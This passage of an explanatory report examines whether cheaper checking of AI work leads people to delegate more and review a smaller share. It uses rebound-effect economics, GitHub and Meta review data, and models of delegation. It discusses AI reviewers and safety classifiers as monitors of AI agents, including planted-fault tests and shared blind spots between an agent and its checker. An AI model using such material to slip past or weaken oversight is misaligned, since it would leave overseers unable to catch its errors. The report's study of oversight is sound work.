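# When checking AI work gets cheap, do people delegate more and check less?

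## What exactly is being asked, and what would answer it?

AI systems write software, draft documents and operate computers for people. People have supervised that work mainly by reading it before it takes effect, and AI systems can now do part of the reading, so checking takes less time and effort. That should lead people to check more, but it also makes handing work to AI more attractive, and people might hand over so much more that they check a smaller share of it. Economists call it a rebound effect when people use more of something because it has become cheaper or more efficient to use.

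A hypothetical software developer works with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks from a short instruction. She used to read their ten code changes a day. She now receives forty, and an AI reviewer has already examined and commented on each one. Whether her team's code is now better or worse supervised depends on several quantities, some of which can rise while others fall.

Delegation means giving an AI system a task that a person would otherwise do, or that nobody would have done. In this example it has quadrupled, from ten changes a day to forty. Verification, or checking, means examining a finished output or a proposed action to decide whether to accept it. The developer's review capacity, the hours of competent human attention available for checking in a given period, has probably not changed. Suppose it is 100 minutes a day, which used to allow ten minutes per change.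 She can still spend ten minutes on each of ten changes and accept the other thirty based on the AI reviewer's approval. The human-checked share, the fraction of delegated items that a person examines before they take effect, then drops from 100% to 25%. Or she can check all forty for two and a half minutes each, which keeps the human-checked share at 100% but reduces check depth, the attention that one check receives. Either way, the machine-checked share, the fraction of items that software examines, rises from zero to 100%.

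Now suppose one change in ten is faulty. A check's catch rate is the fraction of faulty items that it detects, and escaped errors are the faulty items that pass every check and take effect. Say a ten-minute reading catches 60% of faults, a quick skim 20%, and the AI reviewer 80%. Over a five-day week:

| | Before | After, reading a quarter in full | After, skimming everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 50 | 200 | 200 |
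| Faulty changes | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Human-checked share | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| Minutes per human check | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Combined catch rate | 60% | 83% | 84% |
| Escaped errors | 2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Escaped errors per 100 changes | 4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

More faults get through than before, even though each one is much less likely to. This result depends on the AI reviewer's catch rate. If the developer still read a quarter of the work in full, a catch rate of about 88% would bring escaped errors back to two a week, and a higher rate would bring them below that. The calculation also assumes that she finds the faults the AI reviewer missed as easily as any others. If those are the subtle ones, her reading adds less.

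*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the general form of this calculation. If V items arrive in a period and each needs L minutes of proper review, people can review them all only while V × L stays within their capacity C. Once V × L exceeds C, the coverage ratio C/(VL) falls below one (it is 0.25 for the developer with forty changes), and either some items go unread or each gets a less thorough reading. If p is the probability of an error and d is the probability of detecting it, the number of undetected errors is Vp(1 − d). Naito adds that an institution observes only the errors it catches, Vpd. In the invented case, that figure rises from three a week to nearly seventeen, so the team's records would seem to show a great improvement whether undetected errors had risen or fallen.

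### Where the checks happen

Much of the evidence comes from software, where checks leave records. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, a developer or an agent changes an isolated copy of a project and then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge those changes into the main version. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes what follows: automated tests run against the proposal, collaborators discuss it line by line, the author revises it, and someone merges it. A reviewer can comment, approve or request changes, and GitHub's *Pull request reviews* notes that administrators can require approvals before anything merges. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests. Approvals from Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, do not count toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. On projects that require approvals, an AI review is therefore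 additional to a human one, though the human review may consist of a single click.

A human review postponed until after a change goes live does not count toward the human-checked share, because the check must happen "before they take effect". Meta, for example, runs an automated system that sorts code changes by risk. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes two ways for a change written by a person to skip the usual wait. It can go live before a human reviews it or, if it meets stricter criteria, without any human review. A postponed review may still find a fault, but by then the faulty code is already running.

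With approval prompts, an agent operating someone's computer asks the user to allow or refuse an action, such as running a command or editing a file, before taking it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally did this by default, and users grew tired and stopped paying close attention to what they approved. The alternative is auto mode, in which a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. In current versions, interactive sessions start in auto mode unless the user or a setting specifies otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The share of items checked by humans is not comparable between approval prompts and pull requests, because an item is a single action in the first and a finished piece of work in the second.

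### Three claims that need different evidence

People who worry about cheap checking tend to combine the claims that delegated volume rises, that the human-checked share falls, and that oversight gets worse. A real case similar to the developer's shows why these claims should be separated. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers until April 2026. Pull request volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. If those series start from the same months, people reviewed more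 than twice as many pull requests as before, and the number with no recorded human review grew roughly ninefold. Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, did not become more common as a share of the total. The first two claims therefore held at this company, but the little evidence available does not clearly show that errors became more common.

The claim about volume would be supported if people for whom checking got easier then delegated more than similar people for whom it did not. The claim fails if they delegate the same amount and spend the saved time on reading more closely, or on something else. Counting delegated items is not quite enough, because their size can change too. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, found that after an AI reviewer arrived on open-source projects, the average pull request from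 a human account added about 14% fewer lines and touched about a third fewer files, so some of any rise in the number of pull requests could be the same work split into smaller pieces. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so a count would understate the growth in volume.

The share of AI work that people check is hard to measure. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. They found no recorded review on 61% of them and no visible human participation on 84%. But as they note, a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, so the lack of a recorded review doesn't show that nobody checked. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, visible human participation was about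 30% for the former and about 31% for the latter, so the low overall figure may reflect the projects more than the AI authorship.

The share of work that people check does not always fall. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) traced the fraction of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed. It fell from over half in mid-2025 toward 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones, whereas the claim that people check less requires it to rise. The paper also found that the definition of independent review could reverse a result. Agent-written changes fall on one side of the human rate for independent review if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, and on the other side if that developer counts as an author checking their own work. GitHub's rules lean toward the second, stricter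 definition, since a person who assigned work to Copilot cannot approve the pull request that Copilot opens.

To tell whether oversight is getting worse, we need to measure the errors that escape checking. The volume of AI work and the share checked by humans don't measure this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that agents at the payments company Stripe reportedly produce more than 1,300 pull requests a week, but that this number doesn't show how deep the reviews were, how many defects escaped or whether human reviewers changed any verdict. Reverts and follow-up fixes are better evidence, but still weak. He et al. warn that both miss defects and outages, and that the share of work reverted shrinks automatically as total volume grows.

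The most direct test is to plant known faults and count how many each kind of check finds. Anthropic did this with approval prompts and reports the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, the vendor running the study swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. But these limitations can't easily explain such a wide gap. If it holds in ordinary use, moving these decisions to software means that people check a smaller share of commands and more of the dangerous ones are caught.

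Escaped errors can fall per item and rise in total, as they do in the developer's week, so a study needs to report both measures to answer the question fully. Naito argues that the total matters where a single failure can do severe or irreversible harm, because society tolerates a certain number of disasters rather than a certain rate. For a fault that someone can undo in five minutes, the rate per change seems a reasonable measure.

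### Which cost fell?

The claims above don't identify a cause, and cheaper checking is only one candidate. Three costs have been falling, often in the same office in the same year.

A review queue can grow because work gets easier to produce, even if reviewing gets no easier. Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine for databases, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, according to Lamb's *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026). One account opened twelve in under three hours. Lamb, who reviews for the project, attributes the surge to pull requests now taking much less effort to create than to review. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a similar gap. Computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating a task, while slow feedback and the scarcity of experts raise the cost of having humans verify it. As the gap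 widens, firms have a growing incentive to deploy work that nobody has verified. In this model, the volume of work rises and the share checked by humans falls while human checking becomes more expensive, which makes it the main rival to the idea that cheap checking is responsible for both changes.

A tool can also reduce the time people need to check work at the same catch rate. If the developer needed five minutes per change instead of ten, her 100 minutes would cover half of the forty changes instead of a quarter. Taken alone, this raises the human-checked share. Reducing checking time is also the usual aim of scalable oversight, which refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI work they could not check unaided. But whether a given tool saves the reader any time needs to be measured. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomized trial at Meta of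 AI-written patches intended to help authors respond to reviewers' comments. When reviewers could see the patches too, they spent 5.5% longer on each diff. The team then collapsed the patches in the reviewers' view, and the slowdown went away.

When machines check in place of people, the developer still has the same 100 minutes, but it affects how safe it seems to skip a change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) gives an average price of $15 to $25 for one of its AI reviews, which takes about twenty minutes. An AI reviewer's comments can guide a person's reading or replace it, so the same product can fall under either heading. Agarwal and colleagues treat assistance and full automation as separate causes for that reason. In the opening case, which heading applies depends on what the developer does with the thirty changes she has no time to read in full.

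These changes are hard to separate after the fact. At Anthropic, code output per engineer grew 200% in a year, review became a bottleneck, and the company built its AI reviewer in response. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments then rose from 16% to 54%, with a person still giving final approval. Because the extra volume came first, any comparison of companies with and without AI reviewers would find more volume at the companies that have them, even if the reviewers had no effect on volume. A survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a seller of AI code review, has the same limitation. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that half of the respondents said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, 47% said AI agents review the code those agents wrote, and 45% called review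 capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivery. Checking does not seem to have become easy for people who name review as the bottleneck, though a large enough rebound could produce the same complaint.

Even careful studies can combine the effects of easier writing and easier checking. A study by He and colleagues compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and deliberately counts the shift to automated review as part of the effect of adoption. That is sensible if the question is what AI adoption does, but the estimate cannot show how much of the growth came from each effect. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, but the people who switch it on may be the ones who were already delegating the most.

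A cleaner answer requires a case where checking gets easier while the tools for producing work stay the same. Xu and colleagues come closer to this. They compare maintainers before and after GitHub's AI reviewer first appeared in their work, using maintainers it had not yet reached as the comparison group, and find about 10% more pull requests per maintainer. But projects had some control over when to turn the reviewer on, and those expecting many contributions had good reason to do so early. Random assignment would remove this problem, and the Meta trial shows that a company can randomize its review tools. A trial could give an AI reviewer to half the teams in a firm, leave everyone's coding agents unchanged, plant some faults, and record what people delegate, what they read and for how long, and which faults get through. If delegation grew only in the teams with the reviewer, easier checking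 would be the cause. If it grew equally in both groups, the cause would be easier production or something else the whole firm shared.

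## When does cheaper checking shrink the share that people check?

The share of AI work that people check falls when delegated work grows faster than the number of items people can check. Faster checking can increase both, so the share can rise or fall. Economists have studied a similar question about energy use since the nineteenth century, and their method for answering it also applies to checking. The result is different when AI replaces a person's check instead of speeding it up.

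### Rebound in energy use

In *The Coal Question* (1865), a book about how long Britain's coal would last, the English economist William Stanley Jevons predicted that more efficient engines would increase coal use. Some of his contemporaries expected such engines to make the supply last longer, since the same work would take less coal. Monthly Review quotes Jevons's prediction that "new modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption". Efficient engines made coal-powered industry cheaper, so industry expanded, and he thought the expansion would burn more coal than the engines saved.

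The economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes revived the argument in the 1980s. In *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth*, Saunders (1992) analyzed it using standard growth theory and found that efficiency gains can raise total energy use under fairly reasonable conditions, though he did not prove that they do. According to *The Energy Rebound Battle* in Issues in Science and Technology, his result depended on how easily firms could substitute energy for labor, capital and materials. Saunders also found that more efficient labor or capital can raise energy use. Similarly, a review queue can grow because code has become easier to write.

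Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, explain how the rebound effect is measured with the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should use 10 fewer. If people respond in ways that add back 1 kilowatt-hour, they lose a tenth of the expected saving, so the rebound effect is 10%. At 100% the saving disappears, and above that total energy use rises, which is called backfire.

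The direct rebound is extra use of the improved product, as when the owner of a fuel-efficient car drives more. If she spends her fuel savings on a flight, the fuel for that flight is an indirect rebound. The economy-wide rebound includes both, along with the market responses that follow. If Americans need less oil, for example, the world price falls and people elsewhere buy more. Cheaper energy services may also speed up economic growth, which uses energy.

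Economists usually estimate the direct rebound from an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. If a car becomes 1% more efficient, each mile costs about 1% less. With an elasticity of 0.5, the owner then drives about 0.5% more, which cancels half the fuel saving. The owner would burn more fuel than before only if the elasticity were above 1.

Most measured direct rebounds are far below that. Gillingham and colleagues draw on studies of driving, gasoline and household electricity in rich countries, and put the direct rebound over the short or medium run between 5% and 40%, with most estimates between 5% and 25%. People probably respond more in the long run, when they can also change where they live and work, but credible long-run estimates are scarce. The response to AI may also be larger in the long run. A developer can send an agent a few more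 tasks this week, but her employer may need a year or two to reorganize a department around agents.

Estimates for whole economies are larger. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*. The average rebound was 58% in the 21 studies that simulated entire economies and 71% in the 12 that used other methods. Berner, Bruns and colleagues used historical data for the US and four large European economies and found that the rebound reached 78% to 101% within two years.

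Researchers disagree about how far to trust these figures. Simulation results ranged from about 12% to more than 200%, depending on the assumptions. Brockway and colleagues point out that the results are especially sensitive to how easily firms can substitute energy for other inputs, and nobody knows precisely how easily they can. Gillingham and colleagues found little support for backfire, and considered it nearly impossible to establish cause and effect at the scale of the world economy.

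In two simulations from the review, the same 5% gain in efficiency produced an electricity rebound of 27% in the UK as a whole and 131% in Scotland, largely because Scotland exports much more of its electricity. A rebound requires demand for the extra output. This may also apply to delegating work to AI, where the demand would come from a backlog of tasks that become worth doing once they take less effort.

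Gillingham and colleagues also warn against confusing a pure efficiency gain with a product that changes in several ways at once. A Mexican program helped households replace old air conditioners with efficient ones, and the households' electricity use rose. But the new machines may also have been quieter, and the subsidy left the households with more money. An AI reviewer may likewise save a person time, catch different errors and charge a fee for each review, so any extra work after it is introduced is not purely a response to cheaper checking.

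### The condition for checking

Human review time plays the part that fuel plays in the energy studies. If every check is a full one, the human-checked share equals Naito's coverage ratio. With H for the human time available, c for the time that one check takes and N for the number of delegated items, it is

s = H/(cN),

with a maximum of 1.

Suppose a tool makes the developer's own check quicker, perhaps by explaining what each change does, so that c falls and N rises in response. If e is the elasticity of delegation with respect to checking time, N varies as c^(−e) and, by the formula, s varies as c^(e−1). Quicker checks therefore lower the share only when e is above 1, and raise it when e is below 1. If checking time halves, for instance, the share falls by 29% when e is 1.5 and rises by 41% when e is 0.5.

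Checking everything would take cN, and quicker checks increase that time only when e exceeds 1, which is also the condition for backfire. If people respond to quicker checks about as strongly as they respond to cheaper driving, they will check a larger share of what they delegate.

Now suppose that an AI reviewer examines every change, but reading a change still takes the developer ten minutes. She may delegate more because even the changes she doesn't read have had some check. Since c is unchanged, she can't read any faster to offset the growth in N. Once her time is fully used, even a small increase in delegation lowers the human-checked share unless H grows too.

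The table shows both possibilities for the developer, who starts with forty changes and has 100 minutes in every case. In the last column, the AI reviewer is assumed to have the same effect on delegation as quicker checks do when the response is weak.

| | Start | Her own check takes half as long, e = 0.5 | Her own check takes half as long, e = 1.5 | AI reviewer added, her own check unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
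| Minutes per human check | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Changes delegated | 40 | 57 | 113 | 57 |
| Changes she reads | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Human-checked share | 25% | 35% | 18% | 18% |
| Changes she leaves unread | 30 | 37 | 93 | 47 |

With 57 changes delegated, she reads 35% of them if her own checks got faster and 18% if a machine check was added instead. Whether people check a smaller share therefore depends mainly on which kind of checking got easier. When a machine takes over checks, almost any growth in delegation lowers the share, but when people's own checks get faster, delegation has to respond very strongly for the share to fall.

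Xu and colleagues found about 10% more pull requests per maintainer after GitHub's AI reviewer arrived. Suppose the maintainers had no spare review time and added none. The share of pull requests they could review would rise by about 80% if the tool halved the time a human review takes, but fall by about 9% if it left that time unchanged. Volume grows by the same amount in both cases, so a study also has to measure how long people spend on each check.

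The number of unread changes rises in every scenario, including the one where the share checked rises. With H fixed, a small cut in checking time increases the number of unread changes whenever e is greater than the share already being read, which is 0.25 for the developer. That threshold is much lower than 1, and some of the elasticities measured for energy would exceed it. People could therefore check a larger share of AI work and still leave more of it unread.

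The elasticity is also unlikely to stay constant, because checking takes only part of the time that delegation requires. Suppose a firm budgets ten minutes for specifying each task and ten for checking it, and the amount it delegates has an elasticity of 3 with respect to the total time, which would be extremely high for energy. If checking time falls to five minutes, the total falls from twenty minutes to fifteen and delegation grows 2.4 times. People can check only twice as many items in the same hours, so the human-checked share drops by 16%. If checking time falls to one minute, delegation grows sixfold, but people can check ten times as many items, so the share ends up 66% higher than at the start. Even with a response this strong, the share falls at first and then recovers as checking gets faster, because specifying each task still takes ten minutes.

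Demand can also run out. *Energetic and economic aspects of rebound, Part I* (Heun et al., 2025) extends the theory of energy rebound to large price drops and to satiated demand, where people already have as much of a service as they want. A developer who has run out of useful tasks for her agents will spend further savings in checking time on something other than delegation.

### When software does part of the check

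Many checks are mixtures. Automated tests can cover as many changes as anyone submits, while a judgment about whether a change is a good idea may still need a person. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share of items that a workplace can check when part of the checking scales mechanically. If m is the mechanical part, V the human capacity, κ the capacity that the remaining part takes up per item, and G the number of items, the checked share is

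φ = min{1, m + (1 − m) × V/(κG)}.

When m is zero, this is the same as H/(cN) with different symbols. Gan's example sets m at 0.2 and lets human capacity cover half of the load, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If volume doubles, human capacity covers only a quarter, and the share drops to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. If m is 1, checking is fully mechanical and the share stays at 1 regardless of volume.

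The total checked share includes both machine and human checks. In Gan's example, the human part halves from 0.4 to 0.2, while the machine part, m, stays at 0.2. Suppose that, as volume doubles, a new AI reviewer also raises m from 0.2 to 0.6. If people check a quarter of the remaining work, the total is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. The total has risen from 0.6 to 0.7, even though the human part has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1. Whether supervision improved depends on how many faults the AI reviewer catches. Gan leaves that out and presents the formula as a description of capacity only.

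In Gan's model, the extra volume comes from AI making first drafts cheap, whereas this report is about cheaper checking. Extra volume affects the checked share in the same way in both cases. The prediction that this share falls holds only if people's review time is already fully used and nobody can add to it quickly. Gan scores 19,265 descriptions of job tasks by how far each involves producing work or judging it, but acknowledges that these data do not test the prediction.

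### When the number of reviewers changes

Over a few weeks, review hours (H) are roughly fixed. Over a few years, employers can hire reviewers, move people into reviewing or cut review hours. For small changes, the percentage change in the human-checked share is roughly the percentage change in H minus the percentage changes in c and N. If delegation (N) and review hours both grow 10% and c doesn't change, the share stays the same.

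Employers have reasons both to raise H and to lower it. If e is above 1, quicker checks increase delegation so much that checking everything takes more hours in total. Each reviewer also checks more work per hour, so hiring becomes more attractive, and enough hiring would keep the share checked from falling. If e is below 1, checking everything takes fewer hours, so an employer might reassign some reviewers and keep the share where it was instead of letting it rise. An AI reviewer makes such cuts more tempting, because the software may already appear to be doing the job.

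At the company studied by He and colleagues, pull requests roughly doubled relative to the pool of reviewers. If review hours had grown in line with the pool and each review had taken as long as before, the share of pull requests with a human review would have fallen from 89% to about 43%, again assuming that the series start from the same months. It fell only to 68%, so reviewers had spare time to begin with, or they spent more of the day reviewing, or each review got shorter. Reviews could have got shorter because the tools improved or because reviewers read more hastily, and the formula can't distinguish the two. Shorter reviews, which mean a lower c, are an improvement only if the catch rate doesn't fall.

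Hiring can work where enough people are available. Gan reports that reviews at one machine-learning conference kept pace with submissions, at about four per paper. But competent reviewers may become harder to find in the long run if people learn to judge work by doing it. Among other evidence, Gan cites a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger of résumés from about 65 million American workers. At firms that advertised for staff to integrate generative AI, junior employment fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023. The decline came from slower hiring, and senior employment did not change noticeably.

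Fewer juniors now could mean fewer experienced reviewers later. In an illustrative calculation that is not based on data, Gan assumes that 3.3% of senior staff leave each year. A lasting cut in junior hiring would not reduce the number of trained seniors until the smaller cohorts reached that level, and half of the eventual decline would take about another 21 years. The evidence that AI affects hiring is also weaker than it first appears. Gan notes that jobs exposed to AI tend to be ones that people can do from home, and that in another study the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrank sharply once the researchers accounted for remote work.

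### What if human checking stays expensive?

People's own checks may rarely get quicker. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that AI makes work cheaper to produce while human verification stays scarce and expensive. If so, the share of work that people check would fall for reasons other than cheaper human checking.

In the paper's model, every task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power grows, and a cost to verify. For a human, the cost to verify is w × t/S, where w is an expert's wage, t is the time it takes to learn the true outcome, and S is the expert's experience. A compiler, the program that turns code into a form a computer can run, exposes some errors in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether backing a company was a mistake. Experienced people can often spot a problem before the outcome is known, which lowers the cost, but they also earn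 more. If their wages rise faster than their efficiency, verification gets more expensive even as it gets faster.

A firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a person's wage. A person can afford to check the result when checking costs less than some budget B. The verifiable share is the fraction of the agents' work that people can afford to check, which may be more than they actually check.

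For example, imagine an economy with 100 kinds of task. Agents can do 30 of them cheaply, and people can affordably verify 27 of those, so the verifiable share is 90%. More computing power then lets agents cheaply do another 40 kinds, of which people can affordably verify only 15. The share falls to 42 out of 70, or 60%, because the new tasks are harder to verify. Each check costs the same as before, and reviewers are not overloaded. If the new tasks had been as easy to verify as the old ones, the extra computing power alone would not have lowered the share.

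The model also includes a version of Gan's problem with junior staff, in which human checks become more expensive over time. People gain experience from hands-on work and deliberate practice, and lose it without them. If hands-on work is the only source of experience and automation halves that work, experience eventually halves too, and verification costs twice as much at the same wage.

Firms may still deploy work that they cannot afford to verify, because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the risk. In the paper's model, the resulting harm is a "Trojan Horse" externality equal to (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L, where L is the amount of agent labor, s_v is the verifiable share, and τ measures how closely the agents' behavior matches what people intended, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 units of agent labor, a verifiable share of 60% and τ at 0.9, the externality is 0.1 × 0.4 × 100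 = 4 units. If agent labor doubles and the verifiable share falls to 50%, the externality rises to 10 units.

In the model, checking becomes cheap when a firm has AI verify AI, at a cost that falls toward zero as computing power grows. But a checker built like the system it examines will tend to overlook the same mistakes. The paper represents this by multiplying the rate at which agents drift from human intentions by a penalty much greater than one. More and more work then passes verification while becoming less trustworthy. The developer is in a similar position when an AI reviewer replaces her reading, though the model rests on a pessimistic assumption about what the reviewer misses.

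Shared blind spots are a concern, but the paper assumes the size of the penalty instead of estimating it. A machine checker can share some of an agent's blind spots and still catch far more than an inattentive person. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, the classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. But those commands were clearly dangerous, so the result may not extend to mistakes that an agent and its checker would both find plausible.

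The claim that human verification stays expensive is partly a matter of definition. Once software can perform a check reliably, as with an automated test of code, the paper counts that check as execution, not verification. The remaining verification consists of checks that software can't yet do reliably, so its high cost is not surprising. The paper also allows for tools that make an agent's behavior easier to inspect, which would shorten the wait for feedback and reduce the cost of human checks. Where such tools work, c falls and the elasticity condition applies after all.

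The paper derives its propositions from assumed cost curves and has no data on how fast either cost is changing. There is little direct evidence on how long people need to check AI work, and not all of it shows that time falling. Meta found that reviewers were slower when they could see AI-written patches. If their hours and the volume of work stayed the same, that slowdown would cut the share they could check by about 5%.

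## Would a rational worker check more or less when checking gets easier?

A worker who weighs effort against reward checks more closely when her own checks get easier. She checks less closely when there are fewer errors left to find, either because the AI improved or because a machine has already removed most of them. Both changes also make delegation more attractive, and some people who switch from manual work to delegating then produce worse results for their employer. These predictions assume a worker who never gets tired or distracted, so lapses of attention would be an additional effect.

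### One task, two decisions

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who has one task and an AI system that could do it. The developer, for instance, can write a code change herself or have an agent write it. She chooses d, the probability that she delegates, and s, which here means the effort she puts into checking. Both range from 0 to 1. If she finds an error, she discards the agent's work and writes the change herself.

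Let p_w be her chance of success when she works by hand, p_a the AI's chance of success, and φ(s) her catch rate at effort s. The overall probability of a correct result is

p(d, s) = (1 − d)p_w + d[p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w].

The brackets cover the two ways a delegated task can succeed. Either the AI gets it right, or the AI fails and she catches the error and then succeeds herself. The model leaves out false alarms. Her cost is C_w if she does the task manually. If she delegates, her cost is C_a to run the AI plus C_v(s) to check its output, plus another C_w if she catches an error and redoes the task, which happens with probability (1 − p_a)φ(s).

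The worker's payoff is b if the result is correct and −ℓ if it is wrong, minus the cost of her effort. Her employer has more to gain and lose from the result, and bears only a fraction of that cost.

Workers differ in execution efficiency, β, which reduces the effort of manual work, and in verification reliability, α, which raises the share of errors they catch at any given level of checking effort. A worker's payoff changes in proportion to how often she delegates, d, so she delegates either always or never. Workers who check poorly do the task by hand if they work quickly and delegate without checking if they work slowly. Those who check well enough delegate and check.

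Huang and colleagues' default numbers make the developer right 75% of the time by hand and the AI right 65% of the time. A correct result earns her 8 and a wrong one costs her 6. Running the AI is free, checking costs s, and her catch rate is 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs). Suppose β is 0.75, which puts the cost of manual work at 1.25. By hand she expects 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1.25 = 3.25. Delegating without checking gives her 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.10, so she won't do that. Whether checked delegation beats 3.25 depends on α:

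| Checking ability α | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her choice | Manual work | Delegate and check | Delegate and check | Delegate and check |
| Checking effort s | none | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| AI errors she catches | none | 23% | 38% | 56% |
| Correct results | 75% | 71% | 75% | 80% |
| Her payoff | 3.25 | 3.27 | 3.56 | 4.12 |
| Employer's payoff | 7.13 | 6.26 | 7.21 | 8.41 |

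When α reaches about 0.25, the worker switches from doing everything herself to delegating everything. Her payoff barely changes, because she saves 0.58 in effort and loses 0.56 through extra mistakes. Those mistakes lower her employer's payoff by 1.04, while the saved effort raises it by only 0.17. The default numbers set a minimum of 6.4 for the employer's payoff, so a slight improvement in her checking takes her from meeting that minimum to missing it. Her employer is worse off than if she did everything herself until α reaches about 0.38.

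The worker is unbiased and knows exactly how often the AI fails. The harm arises because her stakes differ from her employer's, and Huang and colleagues point out that it would disappear if both had the same payoff.

A slower developer, with β at 0.5, delegates regardless of her checking ability because manual work now lowers her payoff by 2.5. She starts checking once α passes about 0.18, and her effort grows gradually from zero. In this example, the abrupt switch therefore happens only when a developer leaves manual work. Huang and colleagues show that checking can also start with a jump if the first bit of effort reveals very little.

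In the model, better checking ability never reduces delegation. It moves people from manual work or unchecked delegation into checked delegation, and never out of it. Rational choice on a single task therefore doesn't support the worry that easier checking will make workers stop checking. But they may spend less time checking. In the example with β at 0.75, effort peaks when α is about 0.62 and then declines, because a very good checker catches more errors with less work.

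### Is better ability the same as a lower price?

Huang and colleagues vary how well a worker checks rather than what checking costs, but in their default example the two changes have nearly the same effect. The catch rate depends only on ability times effort (α × s), and the cost of checking is proportional to effort. Doubling α halves the effort the developer needs for any given catch rate, which halves the cost of reaching it. Halving the cost per unit of effort also halves that cost. Either way, she makes the same decision about delegating and ends up with the same catch rate, as long as she doesn't hit the upper limit on effort. However, a lower cost per unit always makes her put in more effort, while better ability eventually makes her put in less.

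The match is less exact if checking gets harder the deeper it goes. With a cost of s + s²/2, another example from Huang and colleagues, doubling the worker's ability saves more on a thorough check than halving the cost does, because she avoids the hardest part of the effort.

An AI reviewer that examines the work before she does is a different case because it changes p_a, the accuracy of what reaches her. Suppose it catches 80% of the agent's errors and the agent then fixes them. The work that reaches her is now 93% correct. The return to her own check is proportional to 1 − p_a, so it falls by four-fifths, and with α at 0.40 she rationally stops checking. Even so, 93% of her results are correct, up from 75%. If she believes the reviewer catches 80% of errors but it actually catches 20%, she still stops checking, and 72% of her results are correct. If she had known the true rate, she would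 have kept checking and 78% would have been correct.

Better AI can also worsen results when the worker has no mistaken beliefs. A developer with β at 0.75 who is a poor checker, with α at 0.10, works by hand while the AI is right 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating without checking earns her 3.80, compared with 3.25 for working by hand, so she switches, and her results fall from 75% correct to 70%. This loss occurs only while the AI is accurate enough for her to delegate but less accurate than she is, so it would disappear once the AI's accuracy passed 75%.

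The model has only one task, so it cannot show delegated volume rising, but its formulas suggest what a queue would do. Suppose more work arrives, and the worker's effort on each change becomes twice as burdensome because it takes time from the others. With α at 0.40, she still delegates but catches about 6% of the AI's errors instead of 38%. A tool that doubled her checking ability would bring the figure back to 33%. Easier checking and a growing queue can therefore roughly cancel out, even for someone who responds to both exactly as she should. Huang and colleagues get a similar result when they limit a worker's time: some people who would have worked by hand delegate without checking, and more employers lose out.

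As an illustration rather than a test, Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician reading chest X-rays, and found a catch rate of about 9%. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases. With AI help, that fell to 39.5%, and the clinician took about a third less time. That looks like the harmful switch, but there were only 38 cases, so the drop in accuracy amounts to two of them.

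### Do people respond to the cost of checking?

The best direct evidence is an older set of experiments reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). In these experiments, 731 people tried to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in most of the experiments it was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. The researchers counted how often participants accepted its wrong answers.

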